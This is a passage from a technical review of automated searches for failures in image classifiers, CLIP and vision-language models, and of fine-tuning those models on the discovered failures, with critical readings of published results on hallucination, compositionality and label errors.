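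Some of the successes are not real errors. In one case, SNAFUE made the classifier label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants by pasting in pictures of African elephants. The filter in step 3 let these through because the African elephant is a separate ImageNet class. A pasted patch also covers about 15% of the picture and may hide part of the original object. A defender would have to remove such cases before training. The four steps should also work on CLIP, with caption similarities in place of class scores, but Casper and colleagues did not try this.

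Dreyer and colleagues searched CLIP itself, using unaltered photographs. Their sparse autoencoder represented the final state of CLIP's class token with 30,000 features, at most 64 of which could be active for one image.

To measure how much feature j contributes to the similarity y between an image x and a caption t, they estimated how far y would fall if the feature were absent:

$$R_j(x,t)=y(x,t)-y(x,t)\big|_{a_j=0}\;\approx\;a_j\,\frac{\partial y(x,t)}{\partial a_j}$$

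Here a_j is the activation of the feature. The approximation on the right needs only one gradient computation for all features, whereas the exact difference needs a separate run for each.

The search then looks for features that contribute far more than usual. For each class, Dreyer and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of every feature's contribution on training images of that class. Then, in images from outside the class that CLIP still matched with its name, they flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its mean. Suppose a feature for machinery contributes 0.001 on average to the caption "crane" when the picture shows the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002 (invented numbers). If it contributes 0.013 on a picture of a building site, it is six standard deviations above the mean, so the search flags it.

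After inspecting the flagged features by hand, Dreyer and colleagues sorted the more than 220 failure cases into four kinds:

- ambiguous words, such as "crane"
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- text in images
- spurious visual cues, which tend to appear with a class without being part of it

Among the four sizes of CLIP tested, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, the larger models did better but still made these errors. Fuller captions also helped, especially against text in images, but less reliably with ambiguous words.

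Not all of these cases are suitable for fine-tuning. A picture of a construction crane matches the caption "crane", but in the class list the word means only the bird. A clearer caption would be a simpler fix, since training CLIP to reject the picture would teach it that a correct meaning of the word is wrong. Text in images and spurious cues are better candidates, because in those cases CLIP's answer conflicts with what the picture shows.

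### Sentences that CLIP encodes almost alike

CLIP's errors can also start in the text encoder. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, searched for these errors with a system called MULTIMON. If two sentences describe different scenes but have nearly the same embedding, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them badly. The search needs only the embeddings, without labelled images or gradients.

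MULTIMON first compares all pairs of sentences in a large collection, such as the captions of the COCO photographs. It keeps pairs that CLIP encodes almost alike but that a separate text model, DistilRoBERTa, places further apart. Tong and colleagues gave the 150 most similar pairs from each collection to GPT-4 and prompted it to describe general types of failure. GPT-4 then wrote 82 new pairs for each type, for example "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books". A new pair counted as a success if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88. The search produced 14 types of failure:

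| Type of difference that CLIP misses | Success rate | Type of difference that CLIP misses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | Number of people or objects | 72.0% |
| Quantifiers ("few", "many") | 98.7% | Near-synonyms | 65.9% |
| Past, present or future | 96.2% | Intensity of an action | 62.5% |
| Who does what to whom | 91.5% | Identity of the subject (gender, age) | 62.2% |
| Presence or absence of an object | 91.5% | Actions and states | 41.5% |
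| Spatial relations | 89.6% | Attributes (colour, size) | 35.3% |
| Subtle differences in meaning | 86.6% | Homonyms | 1.2% |

The success rate for homonyms depends partly on the examples GPT-4 wrote. When another language model, Claude, wrote the pairs from the same description, the rate was 51.1%.

GPT-4's descriptions of these weaknesses might have come from its training data instead of the collected pairs. To test this, Tong and colleagues repeated the request without the pairs. GPT-4 then listed only 2 of the 14 types, and its descriptions led to an average success rate of 29.3%, so the examples from CLIP were necessary for finding most of the types.

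High similarity is only indirect evidence of an error, since near-synonyms, for example, should arguably have similar embeddings. Tong and colleagues therefore ran a second check with text-to image generators, most of which used CLIP to encode their prompts. Two of the researchers labelled the generated pictures without knowing which method had produced the sentences. For 80% of MULTIMON's pairs, at least one sentence led to a wrong picture, compared with 20% for pairs from a version that started with random sentences. This is good evidence that the confusions affect image generators, but it does not measure errors in zero-shot classification, where captions usually differ in the name of an object rather than in a word such as "not" or "few".

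Tong and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on the failures but did not do it. The work on two other search systems, DASH and AdaVision, did include fine-tuning. Since the errors arise in the text encoder, retraining only the image encoder would leave the embeddings of the sentences it confuses just as close together. Repairing CLIP would not immediately repair the image generators, because most of them would need retraining to work with the new embeddings.

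### Searching with answers only

A searcher who can see only a model's answers can train a second model to look for its weak points. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, did this for three large vision-language models from the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families, using 1,000 COCO photographs. One model, the questioner, writes questions about a photograph. The target model answers them, and a third model, the verifier, rates the questions and the answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the questioner to obtain a higher reward:

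$$R=\lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C)-\lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, and C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A valid question receives a reward if the answer is wrong, and an invalid question receives a penalty. The two δ terms increase the reward for questions that differ in meaning from earlier successes on the same image or that begin with less common words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the reward and of the penalty.

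When the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was both questioner and target, it answered 47.6% of the valid questions incorrectly. The rate was 32.2% with an untrained questioner and 39.9% with the best method that didn't use reinforcement learning. When Jain and colleagues removed the two δ terms, the rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner repeatedly used a few templates, such as questions beginning "How many". A high failure rate can therefore come from finding the same weakness many times, and such questions would make a poor training set.

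The stronger Qwen3-VL-8B gave wrong answers to 29.4% of the questions from a questioner trained against it. Questions about signs, logos and labels remained difficult for all three target models.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers for these figures. Human annotators agreed with 80% of its verdicts on whether a question was valid and 75% of its verdicts on whether an answer was wrong. Because they disagreed with a quarter of the verdicts on answers, a developer would need to check the failures further before training on them. The developer would also have to supply the correct answers, since the reward requires only a verdict of right or wrong. Some of the errors may arise in the language model, and retraining the image encoder would not fix those.

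### Faults that a search misses

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so a search's success rate can't show how many it missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by implanting 12 known faults, called trojans, in a ResNet50. Each trojan links a trigger to an unrelated class. Afterwards, for example, the network labelled 31% of test pictures containing a fork as "cicada".

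They then applied nine search methods and showed each method's results to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Feature-level attacks and SNAFUE were among the best methods, but no method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. All nine failed on triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture.

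Ordinary faults may be even harder to find than implanted ones, since implanting tends to create unusually strong associations. So the model may still have many faults even if a second search after fine-tuning finds none. When Casper and colleagues replaced the human participants with CLIP, it picked the right trigger less reliably. This is a reason not to rely on CLIP to check discovered failures, especially its own.

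The table compares the six search methods.

| Method | Model searched | Access needed | What it returns | Check for real errors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level attacks | ResNet50 (ImageNet) | Gradients | Synthetic patches | Copy/paste tests with natural images | Printed patches: 31% average confidence in the target class |
| NatADiff | ImageNet classifiers | Gradients | Generated scenes | 22 people; true class seen in 91% of cases | 99% success on ResNet-50, 45–72% on other classifiers |
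| SNAFUE | ResNet18 (ImageNet) | Gradients and activations | Natural images to paste in | Automatic filter, then a person's interpretation | Patches for all nine known attacks |
| Component attribution | CLIP, four sizes | Weights and gradients | Unaltered photographs and the features responsible | Manual inspection | More than 220 failure cases |
| MULTIMON | CLIP's text encoder | Embeddings | Pairs of sentences and descriptions of failures | Blind labelling of generated pictures | 14 types of failure |
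| RL search | Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL | Answers | Questions about photographs | Automatic judge; 75% human agreement on wrong answers | 47.6% of valid questions answered wrongly by the 3B model |

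## Fine-tuning on discovered images and captions

A developer who has fine-tuned a model on discovered failures can test the repair on the same failures, on new inputs of the same kind, or on failures found by searching the fine-tuned model again. Success on the same failures may mean only that the model has memorised them. Success on new inputs of the same kind, such as other pictures of bananas on kitchen counters, shows that the repair generalises beyond the training images. A new search also looks for other faults, whether they were there before fine-tuning or were introduced by it. Most published studies test on new inputs of the same kind but don't run a new search. The studies that trained on images repaired ImageNet classifiers or large vision-language models, while those that trained on captions repaired CLIP itself.

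### Training on feature-level attacks

In an appendix to their 2021 paper on feature-level attacks, Casper and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on attacks made against it. The attacks were patches, changes to one region of a generated picture, and changes to a generated picture's overall texture. For each of five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, they built sets of 1,024 images. Each class made up half of a set, and half of the images contained an attack, so the presence of a patch did not indicate the class. They then trained the classifier to choose between the two classes.

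Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average and by 60 points for patches, the largest gain. Casper and colleagues don't describe using separate test images or trying a new attack on the retrained network, so the gains may come entirely from fitting the training images.

The size of the gains is also puzzling. For scuba diver and snorkel, patch training added 69 points, so accuracy must have started at 31% or less. But half of the images contained no attack, and a network that classified those correctly would have scored at least 50%. Perhaps the figures cover only the attacked images, or perhaps answers outside the two classes counted as errors in the starting accuracy.

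### AdaVision: a search with a person in the loop

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, tested their repair much more thoroughly. In their tool, AdaVision, a person steers the search. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to fetch matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. The user marks some of the tested model's answers as right or wrong. AdaVision then blends the embeddings of up to three of these pictures, preferably failures, with the embedding of the description, and fetches the pictures closest to the blend. Each round moves towards pictures that the model gets wrong. A language model, GPT-3, suggests more descriptions to try. In a study with 40 participants, people found nearly twice as many failures with these adaptive features as with a plain CLIP search.

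They repaired a ViT-H/14 ImageNet classifier, which has no text encoder, and used CLIP only for search. Many of the classifier's errors nevertheless resemble semantic adversarial images. For example, it tended to label a banana on a kitchen countertop as a microwave and a witch flying on a broom as a cauldron.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on 600 pictures, 20 for each of 30 descriptions, covering six ImageNet classes (banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle). Training lasted five steps of 16 pictures each, so if a step means one update of the weights, the model used at most 80 of the 600. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same number of ordinary pictures of the same six classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

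| Test images | Before | After ordinary pictures | After discovered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures for the 30 descriptions, from LAION-5B | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| New pictures for the 30 descriptions, from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Other known faults in the six classes | 61.0 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| Similar scenes with a different correct label | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
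| Five out-of-distribution test sets, the six classes | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

The out-of-distribution sets contain pictures unlike ImageNet's, such as sketches.

The comparison with ordinary pictures is the most useful part of the experiment, because without it readers would have attributed the whole gain to the discovered failures. Fine-tuning on discovered failures raised accuracy by 18.6 points on new pictures for the 30 descriptions and by 6.0 points on the out-of-distribution sets. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures alone raised it by 9.9 and 4.1 points. Training on only six classes probably made the model more likely to answer with one of those six, which helps whenever the test picture contains one.

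If fine-tuning makes a model answer "banana" too readily, the model should do worse on a kitchen that contains a microwave but no banana. Gao and colleagues tested 19 such scenes and found no loss. They also tested faults left out of the training set, such as curling brooms on ice. Accuracy on these rose too, although the model still failed on a quarter of them. However, these faults came from the original model, and nobody ran AdaVision again after fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues recommend several rounds of testing and training. They also warn that smaller models may forget more, and suggest averaging the old and new weights, as the PAINT method does against typographic attacks.

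### DASH: a search through billions of images

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, automated the whole search and applied it to large vision-language models. DASH looks for object hallucinations, where a model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" although the picture contains no leopard. It begins by generating a picture that causes this error. A diffusion model turns a set of numbers C, which normally encodes a text prompt, into a picture q(C). DASH adjusts C to solve

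$$\min_{C}\;\Big[-\log p_{\text{model}}\big(\text{Yes}\mid q(C)\big)-\log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object}\mid q(C))\big)\Big]$$

The first term is small when the tested model is confident that the answer is "yes". The second is small when OWLv2, a separate object detector, has little confidence that the object is present. To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of beads, and OWLv2's confidence that it shows a leopard is 0.05. The loss is 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16. For a picture of a real leopard, the two values might be 0.99 and 0.9, for a loss of 0.01 + 2.30 = 2.31. Without the second term, drawing a real leopard would be an easy way to get a "yes".

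DASH uses the generated images only as search queries. It creates 50 per object, starting from prompts written by a language model, and uses CLIP similarity to retrieve the 20 closest real images for each from ReLAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. It keeps an image if the tested model answers "yes" and the detector's confidence is below 0.1. It then retrieves 50 similar images for each one kept, removes near-duplicates and applies the same two checks. Requiring a group of similar images to pass separates systematic errors from isolated ones. DASH then merges groups with similar CLIP embeddings into clusters. A simpler variant skips the optimisation and searches with the written prompts.

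Augustin and colleagues ran both variants for 380 types of object on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. For PaliGemma, the optimised queries led to 221,700 images and the written prompts to 99,300. Some clusters are easy to explain, such as the pictures of fireboats in which the model wrongly detected a water cannon. It is less clear why PaliGemma detected an apple in pictures of colourful wellington boots and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees. It also detected a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in many pictures of bare mountainsides, perhaps because several peaks are named after the bird.

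Augustin and colleagues checked the detector by inspecting ten images per object from PaliGemma's optimised search. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

The image encoder affects how often these pictures fool a model. Augustin and colleagues tested two vision-language models that share a language model but have different encoders. The pictures fooled the one with CLIP's encoder 60% of the time and the one with SigLIP's 43% of the time. The SigLIP version also recognised fewer objects that were present (77% compared with 83%), so part of this gap comes from a general tendency to answer "yes" less often.

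### What training on DASH's images repaired

Augustin and colleagues then fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, which combines a SigLIP encoder with a small language model. For each object, they sampled 200 discovered images with the correct answer "No" and 400 images of the object with the answer "Yes". They used LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so that the layer computes with W + BA. The correction has rank 8 (Appendix K), so B has eight columns and A has eight rows. The appendix does not name the layers that received corrections, so the encoder may have stayed unchanged while the language model learned to compensate for its errors. In that case, the repair would not carry over to another system that uses the same encoder.

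For each object, DASH left one cluster out of training. PaliGemma's accuracy on these clusters rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 57.6% afterwards. This is a demanding test because a left-out cluster can show a quite different scene from the others. However, the starting score was 0% only because DASH had selected images that fooled this model, so no change to the weights could have lowered it. A comparison with fine-tuning on ordinary pictures, like the one for AdaVision, would have shown how much of the gain came from the discovered failures.

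The other main test was DASH-B, a benchmark that Augustin and colleagues built from DASH's results. It has 1,341 pictures without the named object, which two people checked, and about as many with it. Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. Two stronger models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, had both wrongly answered "yes" for every picture without the object, whereas a picture entered the training set only if both answered "no". The improvement therefore extended to pictures that are probably harder than those used in training.

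The paper reports the original PaliGemma's score on DASH-B as 56.4% in the comparison before and after fine-tuning, but as 62.0% in the list of benchmark results. In both places, the model correctly answered "no" for 26.4% of the pictures without the object, a figure that fine-tuning raised to 45.9%. The two scores differ because the model's rate of recognising an object that was present is 86.4% in the comparison and 97.7% in the list. After fine-tuning, that rate was 90.0%. If the higher figures are right, fine-tuning raised the overall score by 6 points instead of 11.6 and made the model worse at recognising objects that were present.

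Fine-tuning had small side effects on other tasks. Accuracy on POPE, an older hallucination benchmark, fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and average accuracy on two question-answering tests fell from 70.4% to 69.5%. The average captioning score fell from 101.0 to 99.2. On two other hallucination tests, accuracy rose by 2.2 and 0.3 points.

The pictures that do contain the object mattered as much as the failures. Augustin and colleagues first took all of these pictures from the web, where the object is usually large and central. The fine-tuned model then scored 77.7% on the clusters left out of training, but its recognition of objects from the Objects365 dataset, which are often small, fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. When they instead used Objects365's own training pictures for those objects, recognition rose to 73.0%, but the score on the clusters fell to 57.6%. Some of the first model's apparent robustness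 was probably a greater tendency to answer "no".

### Training on generated pictures

DASH trained on photographs and other existing images, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues had proposed training on generated ones. Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, came closer to that proposal, although they too repaired a large vision-language model. Their method starts from a photograph without the target object and adjusts its CLIP embedding c to minimise

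$$-\log p\big(\text{Yes}\mid \Pi(c)\big)+\lambda_1\cos(c,t)+\lambda_2\,\|c-c_0\|^2$$

Here Π is a small network that translates a CLIP embedding into the format of the tested model's encoder, t is the text embedding of the object and c₀ is the original embedding. The three terms favour a false "yes", keep the embedding away from the object's description and keep it close to the photograph. An image generator then draws a picture from the new embedding. In one example, a banana's stem came to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models reported a knife.

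For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this worked on 29.9% of 9,423 starting images. Yazdan Parast and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,000 pictures covering ten objects. Half were discovered failures, and half contained the object. They generated both halves so that the model could not learn to answer "no" to anything that looked artificial. They applied LoRA to all linear layers and also trained the model's word embeddings and output layer.

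Accuracy on POPE rose from 88.7% to 93.2%, but this is probably too favourable because Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained several versions and chose the one with the best POPE score. In a separate test, the share of captions with hallucinated objects fell from 3.8% to 2.9%. Question answering hardly changed, and the captioning score fell from 72.8 to 71.5. When people checked the Qwen pictures, 86.3% of their responses were that the object was absent, so some of the "No" labels were doubtful.

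A discovered picture and a picture of the object usually differ in many other ways, such as background and lighting. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) argues that this makes it hard for a model to learn which difference matters. Its method perturbs an image's pixels until the model hallucinates an object, then fine-tunes the model on the original and perturbed images with a contrastive loss. The two images differ only in the perturbation, but the perturbed image is not a natural failure.

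### Training CLIP on altered captions

The best-known attempt to fix CLIP itself with automatically generated hard examples used captions. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed that CLIP often fails to distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". They traced this to the training objective. The wrong captions in a batch normally describe different pictures, so CLIP can find the right one from its words without using their order. When they shuffled the words of every caption in the COCO test set, CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 34.1% of images, compared with 50.3% for intact captions.

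Their repaired model, NegCLIP, is a CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on COCO with two additions. A program swaps nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts of each caption to produce a false one with the same words. Each batch also includes pictures that CLIP finds very similar to those already in it. If $s^-_{ij}$ is the similarity of image i to the altered version of caption j, the part of CLIP's loss that matches images to captions becomes

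$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(e^{s_{ij}/\tau}+e^{s^-_{ij}/\tau}\big)}$$

The extra terms penalise the model for giving an altered caption a high score. The part of the loss that matches captions to images leaves out the altered captions, because no image fits them. The program alters every caption by rule, whether or not CLIP would have confused the two versions, so the altered captions are not, strictly speaking, discovered failures.

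Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested NegCLIP on their own benchmark, ARO, with these results:

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes of objects | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

They report no substantial loss in image classification or retrieval. Fine-tuning on COCO without the additions helped much less. In the breakdown by relation, where the overall figures are slightly different, it raised accuracy from 59% to 64%, while NegCLIP reached 80%.

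The same breakdown shows that the improvement was uneven. NegCLIP stayed at chance (50%) on "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up almost two thirds of the test cases. The overall figure obscures this because it weights every relation equally, regardless of how many cases each has. Accuracy on "behind" fell from 56% to 29%. Fine-tuning on COCO without the altered captions lowered it to 34%, so most of the drop probably came from the COCO data.

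NegCLIP's training captions and the test captions also came from similar rules, which can produce odd sentences. Anyone can guess that "the grass is eating the horse" is the false caption without looking at the picture. A model trained on rule-based captions might therefore learn to reject strange sentences instead of comparing captions with pictures. *SugarCrepe* (2023) reports that a model with no access to the images beat many vision-language models on the existing benchmarks. *SugarCrepe* replaced the rule-based captions with plausible false ones written by ChatGPT. Training with altered captions brought only limited improvements on this new test, and the paper calls the earlier gains "hugely overestimated".

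Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, found another problem by testing models on captions with a changed word but the same meaning, which they call hard positives. The table gives similarity scores for a picture of brown grass. The model in the middle column comes from a different method that also trains on false captions.

| Caption | Original CLIP | Trained on false captions | Trained on false captions and hard positives |
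|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Training on false captions made the model rank "brown" above "blue", as intended, but it also made the model rank the correct "chestnut" below both. The model had apparently learned to treat any caption with a changed word as wrong. Adding hard positives to the training set reduced this problem. A test with only original and false captions would have missed the problem, because the model ranks those correctly.

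Later work tries to make the training captions less predictable. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) joins two images side by side and swaps a word from one caption with a word of the same type from the other. Each joined image gets one false caption and four true ones, so that the model also sees several correct descriptions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that each encoder represents which attribute belongs to which object, but that the similarity score between image and text embeddings fails to use this information. If so, a fix might only need to change how the two sets of embeddings align, with less risk to what the encoders already represent.

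### Searching the fine-tuned model again

In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) searched for failures in three ImageNet classifiers, none of them CLIP-style. A reinforcement learning agent chose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkening and colour saturation, and received a reward when the classifier confidently misclassified the altered image. A person then selected the failures that mattered most, and Sagar and colleagues retrained the classifier's last layer on them and repeated the search.

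The second search found fewer failures in all three classifiers, with the smallest reduction in the most accurate one. The selected failures became less frequent, but new peaks appeared at other combinations of changes. These peaks were lower than the original ones, and Sagar and colleagues suggest fine-tuning again if they matter to the user. When they applied the method to BART, a model that summarises text, its most common failure likewise moved from texts with a deleted word to texts with a repeated word.

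With only 125 combinations, a search can cover nearly all the places where errors might reappear. Natural images have far more such places, so a second search with DASH or GHOST could find faults that the benchmarks miss. It would not take especially long. At the speeds that Yazdan Parast and colleagues report, optimising DASH's 19,000 queries for PaliGemma would take about 11 days of computing, and running GHOST on its 9,423 starting images would take about a day on one graphics card. Both groups had already run one search of this size, but neither reported a second on the fine-tuned model.

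## Wrong labels, shortcuts and forgetting when a model trains on its own failures

A model fine-tuned on its own failures can do well on held-out failures and still be worse than it was before. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) examines the causes of one such case, in which Qwen3-VL-8B, a large vision-language model, was fine-tuned on questions it had answered wrongly. Qi and Wang trained only LoRA adapters in the language model and kept the image encoder frozen, so their results are evidence about the loop of searching and retraining, but not direct evidence about CLIP's encoder.

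### Why a search collects wrong labels

Qi and Wang generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from the annotations of two photograph collections, COCO and GQA. The two questions in a pair concern the same picture, differ in one detail and have opposite answers. For example, one asks whether there is a car above a skateboard, and the other asks whether there is a car below it. The pairs cover presence, colour, number, position and negation. A pair counted as a failure if either answer differed from the stored label. The model failed on 22.2% of all pairs and on 53.7% of those about position.

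Some of the stored labels are wrong. If an annotator overlooked a dog, the label says that there is no dog, and a model that correctly reports one appears to have failed. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and the model answers a share a of the questions correctly, whatever their labels. The share of wrong labels among its apparent failures is then

$$\frac{e\,a}{e\,a+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

In a hypothetical example where 5% of labels are wrong and the model is 90% accurate, 32% of the failures are label errors. At 98% accuracy, the share rises to 72%. The same annotations therefore become less useful for finding real failures as models improve.

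One of the two researchers inspected 100 failures, 20 of each type. Only 45 were clear model errors, while 37 had labels that contradicted the picture and 18 were ambiguous. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 28% to 47%. Among pairs with clear answers that were drawn regardless of whether the model had failed, the researcher disagreed with only 16.6% of the labels. Wrong labels are less common when the search includes its own check. DASH, for example, uses an object detector, which missed the object in 5.2% of the inspected pictures.

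### Verified failure-driven repair

Qi and Wang call their remedy verified failure-driven repair. It filters the failures, trains on answers that state the correct fact, and mixes in examples of the model's earlier behaviour.

Three other models (Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash) each answer every question from the picture with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", without seeing the stored label or the tested model's answer. A pair enters the training set only if a majority of the three agrees with both labels. Of 45,430 failures, 33.1% passed this check.

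The judges accepted 35 of the 100 inspected failures, of which 30 were real model errors, four were ambiguous and one had a wrong label. They rejected 15 of the 45 real errors, usually because they gave the wrong answer themselves, so the training set probably contains few of the hardest questions. Qi and Wang calibrated the panel of judges on the same 100 failures, so it may do worse on new ones.

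Other researchers have checked labels differently:

- Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, started only from questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong and GPT-4o got right. This should remove many wrong labels at the outset, because a faulty label usually makes both models look wrong. GPT-4o then wrote new examples and graded them. Training without this last filter lowered accuracy on ScienceQA from 73.0% to 72.2%, which was still above the 70.7% of the model without the extra data.
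- Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, used no stored labels. They treated the consensus of several models as the correct answer, on the assumption that the tested model is rarely right when all the others are wrong. Fine-tuning on the resulting failures raised the accuracy of PaliGemma2-3B on questions about diagrams from 76.0% to 85.3%. A consensus avoids faulty annotations but not errors that the models share.
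- Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Informed Image Self-Augmentation for Multimodal Large Language Model Self-Improvement*, generated harder versions of existing pictures, intending to keep the original answer correct. GPT-5.4 judged that only about half of the pictures that had passed a check of their captions did so. Keeping a picture only if the tested model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts raised the share to more than 65%.

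Jiang and colleagues also tried CLIP's own similarity score as a filter, but it was almost useless for two of the three models they tested because nearly all the pictures scored very high, whether or not they preserved the detail that decided the answer. This result matters for the proposal to fine-tune CLIP on generated pictures.

For the training answers, Qi and Wang used templates that begin with "Yes" or "No" and then give the fact, as in "No, there is one truck, not six." The loss for an answer of T text tokens (words or parts of words) is

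$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{w\,\ell_1+\sum_{t=2}^{T}\ell_t}{w+T-1}$$

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the opening "Yes" or "No", and the other terms are the losses on the rest of the sentence. With w = 1 and an average answer of about 11 tokens, the opening word has only 9.2% of the weight. Qi and Wang chose w = 2, which raises this to 16.9%.

Training on a bare "Yes" or "No" repaired slightly more failures but made the model answer "yes" too often. On RePOPE, a version of the POPE hallucination benchmark with corrected labels, the share of "yes" answers rose from 44.1% to 51.7%. Training on the longer answers prevented most of this increase, although training on bare answers did slightly better on independently labelled pairs and was more robust when Qi and Wang reworded the questions.

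The final part is replay. Each batch contained eight pairs of failures and eight general tasks, such as describing a picture. For two thirds of these tasks, the training answer was the original model's response, which should limit how far the fine-tuned model drifts from its earlier behaviour.

### What improved and what broke

Qi and Wang trained on 12,000 verified pairs and tested the model on 1,500 other failures with different pictures. They also built an independent test of 747 pairs, chosen regardless of whether the model had failed on them. One author labelled these pairs without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right.

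The table also includes a test in which the model must choose which of two pictures fits each of two opposite captions. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Held-out failures | Independent pairs, all | Independent pairs, position | Independent pairs, negation | Two-picture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.0 | 87.4 | 66.7 | 88.7 | 74.3 |
| Replay only | 9.9 | 85.3 | 60.7 | 83.3 | 48.4 |
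| Unverified failures and replay | 76.0 | 80.8 | 96.2 | 37.8 | 46.8 |
| Random verified pairs and replay | 73.4 | 92.0 | 96.0 | – | 46.5 |
| Verified failures and replay | 82.8 | 92.4 | 96.8 | 79.7 | 49.6 |

The original model passes 10.0% of its own failures, probably because the test used a slightly different instruction from the search.

Verified repair raised accuracy on the independent pairs by 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 7.5. The whole gain came from questions about position, especially "above" and "below", where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 95.6%. Accuracy on the other four question types combined fell by 1.3 points. Based on these figures, the repair would raise a user's overall accuracy if more than about 4% of their questions were about position.

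Negation accuracy fell because of an imbalance in the training set. Only 6.1% of the training pairs with negation concerned an absent object, compared with half of those in the independent test. When a dog is present, the answer to "Is there no dog?" is "no", and the model apparently learned to give that answer too readily. Its accuracy on absent objects fell from 88.0% to 65.9%, while its accuracy on present ones rose from 89.3% to 93.6%. The held-out failures did not reveal the problem because they had the same imbalance as the training set, and the model corrected 88.9% of those that involved negation.

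The damage was much worse without verification. The model answered only 4.0% of the negation pairs about absent objects correctly, and its overall accuracy fell below the original model's. A developer could easily have missed this, since the model repaired 76.0% of the held-out failures and scored within 0.7 points of the verified version on each of the four development benchmarks Qi and Wang report for it.

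### Answers that depend on the wording

Qi and Wang trained a simple classifier on the text of the questions, without the pictures, to find out how much of the repair could come from wording alone. It correctly answered 73.2% of the held-out failure pairs and 67.3% of the independent pairs. The repaired model correctly answered 82.8% of the held-out failure pairs.

Some of the classifier's clues are easy to identify. In the held-out failures, 281 of the 300 negation pairs concern objects that are present. Answering "yes" to every plain question and "no" to every negated one would solve those 281 pairs, or 93.7%, the same as the classifier's score on negation. Counting questions use the singular only when they ask about one object, as in "Is there exactly one toilet in the image?" Answering "yes" to the singular and "no" to the plural solves 78.7% of the held-out counting pairs.

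The repaired model had also learned such clues. When Qi and Wang replaced every picture with a black one, it still answered 47.5% of the held-out pairs correctly, compared with 1.9% for the original model. But the improvement on position depended on the pictures. On the independent position pairs whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 97.5%.

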